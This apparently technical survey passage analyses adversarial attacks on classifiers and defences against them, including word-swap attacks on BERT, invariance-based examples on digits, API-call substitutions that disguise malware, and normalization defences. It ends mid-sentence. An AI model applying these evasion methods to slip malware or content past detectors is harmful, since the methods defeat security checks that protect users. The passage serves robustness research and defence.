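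Morris and colleagues tested two well-known attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed that an attack should average at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One of TextFooler's rewrites changed the description of a film from "riveting" and a "romantic ride" to "baffling" and a "sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, as most readers probably would.

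Earlier studies had reported much better ratings, possibly because they often asked people how similar two texts were. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is unsafe for children" are very similar, since they differ by only one word, but they mean opposite things. The problem is worse with long texts, because a reader who skims two nearly identical pages may miss the word that changed. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning. The wording of the question is a convincing explanation for the better ratings, but the evidence comes from comparing different studies. A proper test would ask people both questions about the same texts.

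The attacks already had filters that were supposed to prevent such errors. A model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the filter compares two lists u and v by their cosine similarity,

u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A second filter does the same for whole sentences. TextFooler accepted any replacement word with a similarity of at least 0.5. Morris and colleagues raised both limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate then fell from over 80% to under 20%.

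So most of the original successes depended on loose filters. But the lower figure is not an exact count of valid attacks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that the new limits, 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, also exclude swaps that people had accepted.

### How many swaps are really synonyms

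Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often train as a classifier. Each person saw a short stretch of text with the changed word highlighted and rated from 1 to 7 how well the change preserved the meaning.

| Attack | Where the replacement words come from | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
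| TextFooler | Words with similar lists of numbers | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | A language model's guesses | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | A language model's guesses | 1.85 | 3% |

A successful attack usually changes several words, and the team counted it as valid only if every swap was. If p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of valid swaps, then the estimated share of valid attacks is

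Σ p(i)·qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, but only 1.4% of the time if it changes three. With a cutoff of 5 ("somewhat agree"), the team estimated that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks preserved the meaning, depending on the attack.

The formula assumes that swaps succeed or fail independently. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too high, partly because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. But the estimate could also be too low if some texts are easier to reword than others. Suppose that half of all texts are easy to reword, with q = 0.48, and the rest are impossible, with q = 0. The average is still 0.24, but the share of valid three-word attacks rises from 1.4% to 5.5%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but only a very large correction would make most of these attacks valid.

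A more basic problem is that the study measured whether the attacks preserved meaning, not whether they preserved the correct label. Changing "film" to "book" in a bad review would fail the test, but a sentiment classifier should still label the review negative. Some of the attacks that Hauser and colleagues reject must therefore still reveal errors. To find out how many, people would have to label the altered text without seeing the original.

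Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, explained where the bad swaps come from. The PWWS attack looks up a word in WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of the word, and treats all of them as possible replacements. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a fair replacement. But "recommend" can also mean to push for something, so the attack may choose "urge" instead.

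They examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a news classifier, which contained 26,600 swapped words, or more than six per article. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms in the wrong sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, which often broke the grammar. A program decided which sense each word had, and such programs make mistakes. WordNet also draws very fine distinctions between senses, so some of the "wrong" synonyms may read well. Even so, the study by Hauser and colleagues also suggests that PWWS often picks synonyms that don't fit the context, since its ratings dropped from 3.83 when people saw only the word pair to 2.70 when they saw the context.

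The other sources of replacements were worse. Of the 30 candidates that each method proposed for a word, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense for the similar-numbers method, and 0.08 for BERT's guesses at a blanked-out word. BERT sometimes proposed antonyms, which is unsurprising because "bad" fits the gap in "The film was ___" as well as "good" does. Chiang and Lee also found that the usual filters let many bad swaps through, and that the grammar checker missed most wrong verb forms.

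All of these attacks date from 2020 or earlier, and today's language models write much better paraphrases. But small changes in meaning can add up over several steps, which doesn't happen when each step produces an equivalent program. The final text therefore still needs to be checked against the original, for example with Kaneko's filter.

### Annotators and model judges since 2025

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered worked solutions to mathematics problems to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They added redundant steps, reordered steps that did not seem to depend on each other, or inserted confident phrases such as "clearly". To check these transformations, three graduate researchers examined 500 altered solutions without knowing which kind of change they were looking for.

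| Change | Final answer preserved | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps added | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Steps reordered | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Confident phrases added | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Their agreement was good (0.82 on a measure where 1 is perfect), and these rates are far better than those of the synonym attacks. The difference between the columns also matters, because a solution that uses a result before deriving it can still have a correct answer. Such a solution kept its label in this study, where the label depended only on the final answer, but a model that scores individual steps would be correct to give it a lower score. The team removed the invalid solutions it found, but if the 500 were typical of the roughly 5,000 in the study, some invalid ones remained among the unchecked solutions, particularly the reordered ones.

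Checking by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use a language model instead. In October 2026 IBM Research described a service that offers 68 text transformations for robustness tests, from doubled spaces to paraphrases. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, tested whether they preserve meaning by showing 313 pairs of texts to a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B. The model judged the meaning to be the same in every pair with formatting changes, in 74% of pairs with word-level changes such as typos, synonyms and dropped words, and in only 15% of pairs with transformations intended to change the content. These results show that it can at least tell large changes from harmless ones.

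Tran also measured how many characters each transformation changed, to make sure that the judge wasn't just approving texts that looked identical. This is a sensible check, but it can't show whether the verdicts were right. The 74% could mean that about a quarter of the word-level changes damage the meaning, or that the judge is too strict, and only human ratings of the same pairs could settle which. The judge may also be too lenient, since it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". All the pairs came from six original texts, and Tran describes the figures as a demonstration that the method works, not as a validated ranking.

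How far to trust such a judge depends on how the rewrites are used. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 rewrites, 20 of which have actually changed the label. If a classifier correctly changes its answer on those 20 and wrongly changes it on 30 of the 980 valid rewrites, the test reports 50 successful attacks. The judge was wrong about only 2% of the rewrites, but 40% of the reported successes are invalid. A 2% error rate hardly matters when estimating the average effect of typos, but it does matter when counting successful attacks. The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the successes rather than of all the rewrites, where the judge's error rate is much lower.

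### Images: which rotations are safe

People easily recognise a slightly tilted photograph, but rotating a digital image is more complicated. The image is a grid of pixels inside a frame, and only quarter turns of a square image move every pixel exactly onto a position in the grid.

Any other angle pushes the corners out of view. When a square image turns by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the share of the original picture that stays inside the frame is

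2 / (1 + sin θ + cos θ).

A square picture rotated about its center keeps 85% of its area in the frame at 30 degrees and 83% at 45 degrees. The lost corners are empty for a handwritten digit in the middle of a black square, but in a photograph they may contain the labeled object, such as a bird. Engstrom and colleagues ran a check that avoids this loss by putting a wide border around the picture.

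The computer also has to estimate pixel values, because after most rotations the new grid points fall between the old ones. The usual method, interpolation, takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels. A point halfway between a white pixel and a black one becomes grey, so fine stripes can fade into an even grey. Rotating the image back does not restore them. Most rotations on a pixel grid lose a little detail each time, although every rotation in geometry has an exact inverse. An attacker who is allowed to chain rotations can therefore blur an image until nobody can recognise it, even if it ends up at its original angle.

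The safe range of angles also depends on what the image shows. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 after a half turn, but a 0 is still a 0. For symmetric shapes, the safe angles may not form a single range. A square looks like a diamond when turned by 45 degrees and like a square again at 90, so a classifier that must distinguish squares from diamonds should tolerate turns close to 0 or 90 degrees but not those in between. The designer must therefore either set a separate limit for each class or choose one limit that suits the most sensitive class. To find these limits, the designer can show people the rotated images without the originals and record the angle at which people start to label them differently.

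## What happens when the relation is too large or too small

A list of allowed transformations can leave out some that preserve meaning or include some that change it. Suppose a shop sorts shoe reviews into positive and negative, and its engineers list the words that an attacker may swap. If they forget that "cheap" can become "inexpensive", a classifier that withstands every listed swap may still change its answer when an attacker makes that one. If they list "cheap" and "shoddy" as synonyms, a classifier that withstands every listed swap has to give "These shoes are cheap" and "These shoes are shoddy" the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

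An omission can expose more than one input. If the list lacks the arrow x → z, an attacker who makes that change can then apply every listed transformation to z, so the inputs actually reachable from x include everything in T(z). The classifier may handle these inputs correctly, but is not guaranteed to. In the authorship tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy fell considerably when the attacker used transformations that the defence had left out.

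A false arrow is harder to notice because the usual tests take their labels from the same relation. Researchers who measure robust accuracy give every member of T(x) the label of x. If "cheap" can become "shoddy", they count "positive" as the correct answer for the shoddy shoes. A classifier can then pass by ignoring the difference between the two words, but fails if it labels both reviews correctly.

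### Digits that change while the answer stays the same

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an input whose true label has changed although the model's answer has not. They built an image network that discards no information, so they could calculate the exact input from its full output. Only 1,000 of the output numbers, one per class, affect the prediction. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first.

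That definition puts no limit on how much the input may change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added one, because otherwise any ordinary 3 that a model mistakes for an 8 would count as a successful attack on an 8. Write O(x) for the true label of x. If the model classifies x correctly, then x* is an ε-bounded invariance-based adversarial example when

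f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

People must also be able to recognise x* as some other digit, so a meaningless scribble doesn't count. No such example could exist if every change of size ε or less preserved the true label, so finding one proves that the ball of radius ε is too large.

The team's automated attack starts from a handwritten digit, say an 8, and searches for the nearest image of a different digit among training images that it has rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted and resized. One version then copies as few pixels as possible from that image into the original. It groups the pixels that differ, tries every combination of groups, and uses an image-generating model to pick the result that looks most like a real digit. Its successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. The other version moves every pixel towards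 the target image by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels changed, automated | 55% |
| L_∞ change of 0.3, automated | 21% |
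| L_∞ change of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L_∞ change of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L_∞ change of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The high figure in the last row is less surprising given how much a limit of 0.4 permits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background. At a limit of 0.5, the attacker could turn every digit into the same plain grey square.

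Models that resist small changes did badly on the images with new labels. The table compares each model's robust accuracy, scored as usual against the original labels, with how often it agreed with people on the successful automated attacks. Binary-ABS is a defence that first turns every pixel black or white.

| Model | L_∞ limit | Robust accuracy, original labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
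| Undefended | 0.3 | 0% | 33% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0.3 | 92% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 0.3 | 77% | 0% |
| Undefended | 0.4 | 0% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 0.4 | 60% | 8% |

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already shown why using a threshold to turn each pixel black or white is risky. Most small changes don't push a pixel across the threshold, so they are removed before the image reaches the classifier. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 with strokes fainter than the threshold, those strokes are removed too, and the classifier receives the same image for both digits.

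Proving that a model is robust doesn't solve the problem. One model from 2019 is proven to label 87% of test digits correctly under any L_∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at this limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people on 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images it agreed with people on only 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

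One would expect these results from a model that almost never changes its answer, since people had given new labels to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it covers many images whose true label has changed. If the hand-made images are typical, at least 75% of digits (87% + 88% − 100%) have both a certificate and an altered version with a new label, and the model is certain to get that version wrong.

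A smaller ball reduces the problem but does not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models against changes of increasing size, and the models agreed with people less as the size grew. Even a model trained against changes of size 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to invariance attacks at 0.3 and above. Training a model to ignore small changes seems to make it ignore some larger ones too.

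The evidence is limited because the comparison at 0.3 depends on only 21 images and all the models classify handwritten digits. The team chose digits because no other image task had models that resisted such large changes. For photographs, the team shows only that the same conflict exists. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can be as small a change in Euclidean distance as adding noise that nobody would notice. For text, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly found that certified training made models more robust to synonym swaps but more vulnerable to antonym swaps, which change the label and should change the model's answer.

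### Why ordinary test data hide the mistake

A model can be too robust and still score well, as shown by a small artificial task adapted from one that Tramèr and colleagues analyse. Each input has two numbers. The first, x₁, is always 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second, x₂, is 1 or −1, and it has the same sign as x₁ in 99% of the training and test data.

Suppose an attacker may change each number by up to 0.99. The attacker can then flip the sign of x₁, which changes the true label, but cannot flip the sign of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has a robust accuracy of 99%. A classifier that uses only x₁ classifies every input correctly, altered or not, but has a robust accuracy of zero.

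Real data can contain features like x₂ because researchers clean and standardise the data. In the usual dataset of handwritten digits, for example, a large number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, even though using a thinner pen reduces that number without changing the digit.

Adding correct transformations to training is a partial remedy, because it can make a false one harder to learn. When the team also rotated and shifted the training digits, the models became less resistant to large pixel changes and matched people's labels more often. But models trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended model on the altered digits.

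### A perfect distance or relation would already solve the task

An ideal distance would include every harmless change and no change that alters the label. Euclidean distance does not do this. If the task is to say whether an image contains the white line described earlier, a radius of 5 makes both errors, because it includes the image with the line erased and excludes the one with the line shifted.

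Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for every x, every input with the same label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. They show in Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

The proof converts an aligned distance into a perfect classifier and vice versa. The classifier stores one labelled example of each class, such as one image of each digit from 0 to 9, and gives a new image x the label of the stored example nearest to it under the aligned distance. If x is an 8, alignment guarantees that the stored 8 is closer to x than the other nine images are, so the label is always right. In the other direction, a perfect classifier f gives an aligned distance that is 0 between x and z if f(x) = f(z) and 1 otherwise.

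Alignment is a demanding condition because it requires every 8, in any handwriting, to be closer to a given 8 than any 3 is. A distance can be useful to a defender without meeting this condition. A small enough ball around a clearly written digit contains only images with the same label, and robustness inside it is worth having. The lemma only rules out an easy way to avoid both errors everywhere.

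The argument carries over to relations. Suppose x →* z holds exactly when x and z have the same true label. A classifier can keep one labelled example per class, as before, and label x by searching for an example that can reach it. Only the example from x's true class can reach x, so the search eventually finds the right label, though it may take too long to be practical. Conversely, a perfect classifier f gives a perfect relation, which contains (x, z) whenever f(x) = f(z). The distance of 0 or 1 in the proof of Lemma 4 encodes this same relation.

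A designer who could write down such a relation wouldn't need to train a classifier. Useful relations therefore link only some of the inputs that share a label, and the classifier has to learn the rest. For instance, the API substitutions connect versions of one malicious program but don't connect a password stealer to ransomware, so the detector has to learn from examples that both are malicious.

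Leaving a valid transformation out of the relation does harm only when an attacker uses it, but including one that changes the label can cause mistakes on ordinary inputs even if nobody attacks. The omission may still be worse in a security system with many attackers, so a designer who is unsure about a transformation needs some estimate of how often attacks will occur.

### Meaning lost over many small steps

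A relation can be too large even if every arrow in it looks acceptable. *Words with attitude* (Kamps and Marx, 2002) studied the emotional meaning of adjectives by counting the synonym steps between them in WordNet, the dictionary that some word-swap attacks use. Only four steps lead from "good" to "bad", through "sound", "heavy" and "big". Good teeth are sound teeth, a sound sleep is a heavy sleep, a woman heavy with child is big with child, and a big headache is a bad headache. If an attacker may chain these swaps regardless of context, a classifier that gives both ends of every arrow the same label must also give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label.

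Small rotations have the same problem, since a chain of them can turn a handwritten 6 into a 9. Someone who compares only neighbouring images in the chain may approve every step.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested longer texts by having language models translate English documents into another language and back up to 100 times, with instructions to preserve all the original meaning. One news item originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car. After 10 rounds through Thai, a bus had received the fine, and after 50 rounds the bus was receiving compensation.

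Some steps lost meaning faster than others. Translation through French, German or Dutch did much less damage than translation through Thai. When each round passed through four languages and used two models, only 5.4% of the statements in the text still matched the original after 10 rounds. Repeated rephrasing in English also lost facts steadily. But with almost no randomness in the model's choice of words, accuracy on the French route dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. Stricter instructions also helped. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

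Repeated paraphrasing doesn't always cause drift. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased sentences 15 times in a row and soon began to alternate between two similar wordings. The models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve more of the meaning. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that texts usually settle into a fixed wording or a short cycle when the model always picks its most likely next word. But an attacker can steer away from such a cycle by choosing among many paraphrases at each step, so this tendency offers little protection.

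### Keeping long chains under control

The simplest way to limit drift is to cap the number of steps. If each word may change only once, "good" can become "sound" but not "bad", and if an image may turn by 10 degrees at most three times, a 6 can't become a 9. But the number of steps is a poor measure of damage. Renaming 50 variables takes 50 steps and doesn't affect what a program does, while replacing "cheap" with "shoddy" takes one step and can reverse the meaning of a review. It is better to give each transformation a weight, as Kulynych and colleagues do, and to set the weight of exact equivalences to zero.

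Another remedy is to compare each result with the original, as Kaneko's filter for paraphrases does. The reachable set then becomes

{ z : x →* z and s(x, z) ≥ c },

where s measures similarity and c is the lowest value allowed. Like a distance, however, s is hard to get right. If it accepted exactly the texts with the right label, one labelled example per class would again be enough to classify everything. The check also needs the original, which a deployed classifier never sees. It is therefore useful for building training and test data, but it can't screen incoming messages.

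Checks on individual steps are still needed when whole texts are compared. Morris and colleagues removed one filter at a time from the stricter version of their attack on film reviews. The success rate rose from 10.6% to 28.7% without the comparison between whole sentences, and to 52.9% without the limit on individual word pairs. Each filter was therefore blocking rewrites that the other let through. However, nobody rated the additional successes, so some of them may have been valid.

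Allowing only exact equivalences prevents all drift and suits programs. In ordinary text, it would exclude almost every substitution, since even "film" and "movie" differ slightly in tone, and would leave no defence against an attacker who swaps synonyms. A sensible compromise is to allow unlimited chains of proven equivalences, but limit all other changes with a budget and compare the result with the original.

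### One rewrite, different tasks

Whether two inputs count as equivalent also depends on the classifier's task. Swapping "why" for "wherefore" is harmless in spam detection but matters when dating a text. Similarly, changing a banana from green to yellow doesn't matter when naming the fruit, but it does when judging ripeness.

Renaming variables doesn't change what a program does, so a malware detector should ignore it. It doesn't change who wrote the program either, but it removes evidence of the author's identity. Wang and colleagues point out that programmers who want to stay anonymous can randomise names, encrypt their code or standardise it more thoroughly to remove their personal habits. If the relation includes renaming, a robust attribution model has to ignore names and may lose accuracy, even though no transformation in the relation changes the true author.

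A relation that is too large can leave a robust model with almost no accuracy. The authorship data, for example, contain solutions by 204 programmers to the same eight problems. Suppose that all the solutions to a problem behave identically and that the relation allows every rewrite that preserves behaviour. An attacker could then turn any programmer's solution into any other's. A robust model would have to name the same author for all 204 solutions to a problem, so it would be right about only one of them, or 0.5%. In malware detection, the same relation would not reduce accuracy, because two programs that behave identically are either both malicious or both harmless.

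## Replacing each input by a standard form before classifying it

An attacker may be able to turn one program into thousands of equivalent versions. A defender can turn them all back into a single version before the classifier receives anything. Wang and colleagues call this defence normalize-and-predict. It has three steps:

1. Choose a normalizer N, a function that replaces each input x by a standard representative N(x), its normal form.
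2. Replace every training example (x, y) by (N(x), y) and train a classifier f on the results in the usual way.
3. When a new input x arrives, compute N(x) and return f(N(x)).

If every member of T(x) has the same normal form as x, then f receives the same input whichever member the attacker chooses, so its output can't change. This holds for any f, such as a neural network or a random forest, and for any search method the attacker uses.

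In the malware detector, for example, Wang and colleagues replace the separate entries for a group of equivalent API calls with one entry, which is 1 if the program uses any call in the group. A program then produces the same list of zeros and ones whether it uses call A, call B or both.

Choosing N is the hard part, because merging too many inputs lowers the classifier's accuracy and merging too few still lets the attacker move an input to a different normal form.

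### Why merging equivalent inputs costs no robust accuracy

Wang and colleagues choose one member of each equivalence group and let N return it for every input in the group. They prove in Theorem 1 that, if a classifier can be any function from inputs to labels, at least one classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy gives the same label to all inputs within each group. A defender can therefore compute that classifier from normal forms alone.

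The proof starts from a best classifier that gives different answers for two inputs x and z in the same group. It changes the answer at z to match the answer at x and shows that robust accuracy doesn't fall. This repairs one pair, but other pairs may still get different answers. With infinitely many inputs the repairs might never end, so it is simpler to repair every group at once.

For any classifier f, let f′(x) = f(N(x)). Then f′ gives every member of a group the answer that f gives the group's representative, so f′ agrees with f on any group where f already gives every member the same answer.

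Suppose f gives the correct label y on every member of T(x), and let z be any member of T(x). The attacker can turn z into N(z), because the two are in the same group. So x →* z →* N(z), and N(z) is in T(x). Therefore f′(z) = f(N(z)) = y. Since this holds for every z in T(x), f′ is correct under attack wherever f is, and its robust accuracy is at least as high. Applying this to an f with the highest robust accuracy proves the theorem.

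The proof uses only one property of N, that the attacker can turn any input into its normal form. This explains why merging along one-way arrows lowered the best robust accuracy in the seven-input example. Suppose x can become z₁ or z₂, neither z₁ nor z₂ can change, and N merges all three. Whichever input is the representative, at least one of the others can't reach it, so the proof fails.

Merging x with only z₁ would be harmless, since x can become z₁. But it would not make the classifier robust at x, because the attacker could still choose z₂. For transformations like these, Wang and colleagues propose adversarial training on the normalized inputs.

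The proof needs a small change for malware detection, because developers of harmless software don't disguise their programs. If f labels a harmless program correctly but labels its group's representative malicious, f′ mislabels the program. To fix this, the modified f′ labels a whole group harmless whenever f labels any member harmless. This lets no additional malware evade detection under attack, because any malware that can be transformed into a member of the group can also be transformed into the one f labels harmless, so it could already evade f.

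The theorem doesn't rule out a loss of clean accuracy. Normalization also removes clues that currently help the classifier, such as malware authors' preference for the open-source API call over the secured one.

### A task that becomes linear after normalization

Normalization can also let a simpler model do the job. Wang and colleagues give an example with five features, which can stand for API calls A, A′, B, C and D. Calls A and A′ do the same thing, so the attacker can replace either with the other or use both. A program is malicious if it uses at least one of these combinations:

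- B and C
- B, and A or A′
- C and D, and A or A′.

A linear classifier gives each call a weight, adds the weights of the calls that a program uses, adds a bias b, and answers "malicious" if the total is positive. No linear classifier gets all of these four programs right:

| Calls used | Correct label | Required total |
|---|---|---|
| A′, B | malicious | w_A′ + w_B + b > 0 |
| A, C, D | malicious | w_A + w_C + w_D + b > 0 |
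| B, D | harmless | w_B + w_D + b < 0 |
| A, A′, C | harmless | w_A + w_A′ + w_C + b < 0 |

The two malicious totals add up to the sum of all five weights plus 2b, and so do the two harmless totals. This sum must be positive for the malicious pair and negative for the harmless pair, so the four requirements contradict each other.

The problem may not show up in ordinary data, because a linear classifier can label every program correctly if none of them contains A′. But an attacker can turn {A, B} into {A′, B} and {A, C} into {A, A′, C}, and then all four requirements apply.

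After normalization, a single feature records whether the program uses A or A′. Give it a weight of 0.4, give B, C and D weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and set the bias to −1. The three malicious combinations then have these totals:

- B and C: 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2
- A or A′, and B: 0.4 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.1
- A or A′, C and D: 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1.

All the weights are positive, so adding more calls to a malicious program keeps its total above zero. For harmless programs, it is enough to check the largest sets of features that contain none of the three combinations:

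- B and D: −0.1
- A or A′, and C: −0.1
- A or A′, and D: −0.4
- C and D: −0.3.

Every other harmless program uses fewer calls and has a lower total, so this classifier labels every input correctly, before and after any attack.

The example shows that normalization can reduce the capacity a model needs. The benefit is smaller for a neural network with a hidden layer, which could compute "A or A′" without normalization. But the network would have to learn this from examples for each of the nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent calls, while a normalizer has the equivalences built in.

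### Normalizing source code by lowering a count

With API calls, computing the normal form is easy. Source code is harder, because a program's equivalence group may be far too large to search for its representative. Wang and colleagues use a shortcut. They add up the counts of 16 syntactic features, such as the number of `for` loops, and keep only those of the attacker's transformations that lower the total. The normalizer applies them until none is left to apply. These are some of its rewrites:

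| What it counts | What it does |
|---|---|
| `for` loops | Turns them into `while` loops |
| "And" and "or" inside the condition of an `if` | Splits it into several `if` statements |
| C-style printing commands | Replaces them with `cout` |
| `true` and `false` | Replaces them with 1 and 0 |
| Programmer-defined type names | Replaces them with the original types |
| Variables and functions that the program never uses | Deletes them |

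Each rewrite lowers the total by one, and the total can't fall below zero, so a program with a total of 40 needs at most 40 rewrites. The four programs p₀ to p₃ all end up as p₂, which has a `while` loop, `cout`, and the numbers 0 and 1. The normalizer changes the loop and the printing command in p₀, and changes `false` and `true` back into numbers in p₃.

Wang and colleagues want each rewrite to be reversible, so that a program and its normal form stay in the same equivalence group. Not every rewrite on their published list is reversible. For example, one converts `float` numbers to the more precise `double` type, and no rewrite converts them back. This doesn't reduce the best possible robust accuracy, because the proof above only requires that the attacker can reach the normal form, and the normalizer uses only the attacker's own transformations. The conversion may also change the program's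 behaviour, since `double` rounds differently.

The normalizer covers 35 of the 42 transformations in the attack by Quiring and colleagues. It leaves out function in-lining, because other files in a large project may call the function that in-lining removes. It also leaves out renaming, because names are evidence of who wrote a program.

### When rewriting leads to a single result

The count guarantees that the normalizer stops, but two equivalent programs may still end up in different forms, and Wang and colleagues call the result an approximate normal form. Rewriting theory, which studies systems that repeatedly replace one expression with another, gives the exact conditions under which the result is unique.

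A set of rewrites is terminating if no chain of them goes on forever. Any measure that falls with every rewrite and can't fall forever guarantees this, as *On Equivalence Checking for Orthocomplemented Bisemilattices in Log-Linear Time* (2021) explains. A set of rewrites is confluent if, whenever one chain leads from x to u and another from x to v, further rewrites can bring u and v to a common result w.

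*Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (2025) explains that termination gives every expression at least one normal form, meaning a form to which no rewrite applies, and that confluence gives it at most one. If u and v are both normal forms of x, confluence lets us rewrite both to a common w. But no rewrite applies to either, so u = w = v.

When both conditions hold, any two inputs connected by rewrites have the same normal form, even if some of the connecting steps run backwards. So if each of the attacker's transformations is one of the normalizer's rewrites or the reverse of one, every input in T(x) has the same normal form, and the classifier is robust at x.

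Termination fails if the normalizer includes both `for`-to-`while` and `while`-to-`for`, since it can then go back and forth forever. Confluence can fail even when every rewrite lowers a count. Take these two rules:

- a × 2 → a << 1
- (a × 2) / 2 → a

The symbol << shifts the binary digits of a number to the left, and a shift of one place doubles the number. Suppose the count is the number of multiplication and division signs, and ignore numbers too large for the computer to store. The second rule turns (a × 2) / 2 into a. But if the normalizer applies the first rule before the second, it gets (a << 1) / 2, and neither rule applies to that. An attacker who can also apply the rules backwards can therefore turn a into (a << 1) / 2, which the normalizer leaves unchanged, so the classifier receives a different input. Adding a third rule, (a << 1) / 2 → a, fixes this.

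Max Newman proved in 1942 that when the rewrites terminate, testing confluence only requires checking pairs of single steps from the same starting point, not every pair of chains. In practice, this means looking for rules that apply to overlapping parts of an expression, as the two rules above do with a × 2. This often works, but *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) notes that no algorithm can decide termination or confluence for every set of rules.

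Compiler writers have the same trouble choosing the order of their optimizations. *egg* (2020) describes equality saturation, a method that avoids the choice by keeping every equivalent form the rules produce and picking the best one by a chosen measure at the end. With a fixed way of breaking ties, the result could serve as a normal form. Given rules that work in both directions, the method would reduce `(a << 1) / 2` to `a` without the third rule. However, the collection of forms may keep growing, and *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* proves that no algorithm can always tell whether the growth will stop.

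A normalizer without a unique result still helps. It leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from and, for the reason given above, doesn't lower the best possible robust accuracy. But it doesn't guarantee that every attack within the relation will fail.

No useful normalizer for a general-purpose programming language can give all equivalent programs the same normal form. Suppose a computable normalizer N did. Then whether a program has normal form n would depend only on what the program does, and running N would decide it. By Rice's theorem, a decidable property of this kind holds for either all programs or none. N would therefore give every program the same normal form, and the classifier could not tell any programs apart.

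### Typos and words that share them

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to misspelled text. The attacker may make one typo in each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but may not change the first or last letter. These rules allow 431,842,320 versions of the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable". The defender replaces each word with a code, and the classifier receives only the codes.

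Jones and colleagues want the codes to have two properties. Stability means a word keeps the same code when someone misspells it. Fidelity means different words have different codes, so the classifier can still tell sentences apart. Giving every word the same code would be perfectly stable but useless for classification.

The typo relation goes only one way, from words to misspellings. "At" can become "aet" by inserting an "e", and "abet" can become "aet" by dropping the "b", so nobody can tell from "aet" which word the writer meant. Likewise, "abet" and "about" can both become "aboet".

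The most stable scheme joins any two words that share a typo and gives each connected component of the resulting graph one code. "At", "abet" and "about" then all have the same code, although "at" and "about" share no typo. The scheme thus loses the distinction between two common words only to protect "abet", a rare one.

A looser scheme puts "at" in one cluster and "abet" and "about" in another. When a misspelling could come from several words, it gets the code of the most common one, so "aet" counts as "at" and "aboet" as "about". Every typo of "at" or "about" then gets the same code as the correctly spelled word. Only "abet" is unstable, because some of its typos get the code for "at".

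Jones and colleagues choose clusters by weighing two costs. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w. The instability is

S = Σ ρ(w)·(number of different codes that w and its typos can have).

For the loss of fidelity, each word w has a vector v(w) with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, and m(w) is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its cluster. The loss is

F = Σ ρ(w)·‖v(w) − m(w)‖².

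F is small when a cluster contains one common word and some rare ones, and large when it contains several common words. The method starts with every word in its own cluster and keeps merging the pair that most reduces γF + (1 − γ)S, until no merge helps. The team set γ to 0.3. If the vocabulary contained only these three words, with frequencies of 70% for "at", 29% for "about" and 1% for "abet", the costs would be:

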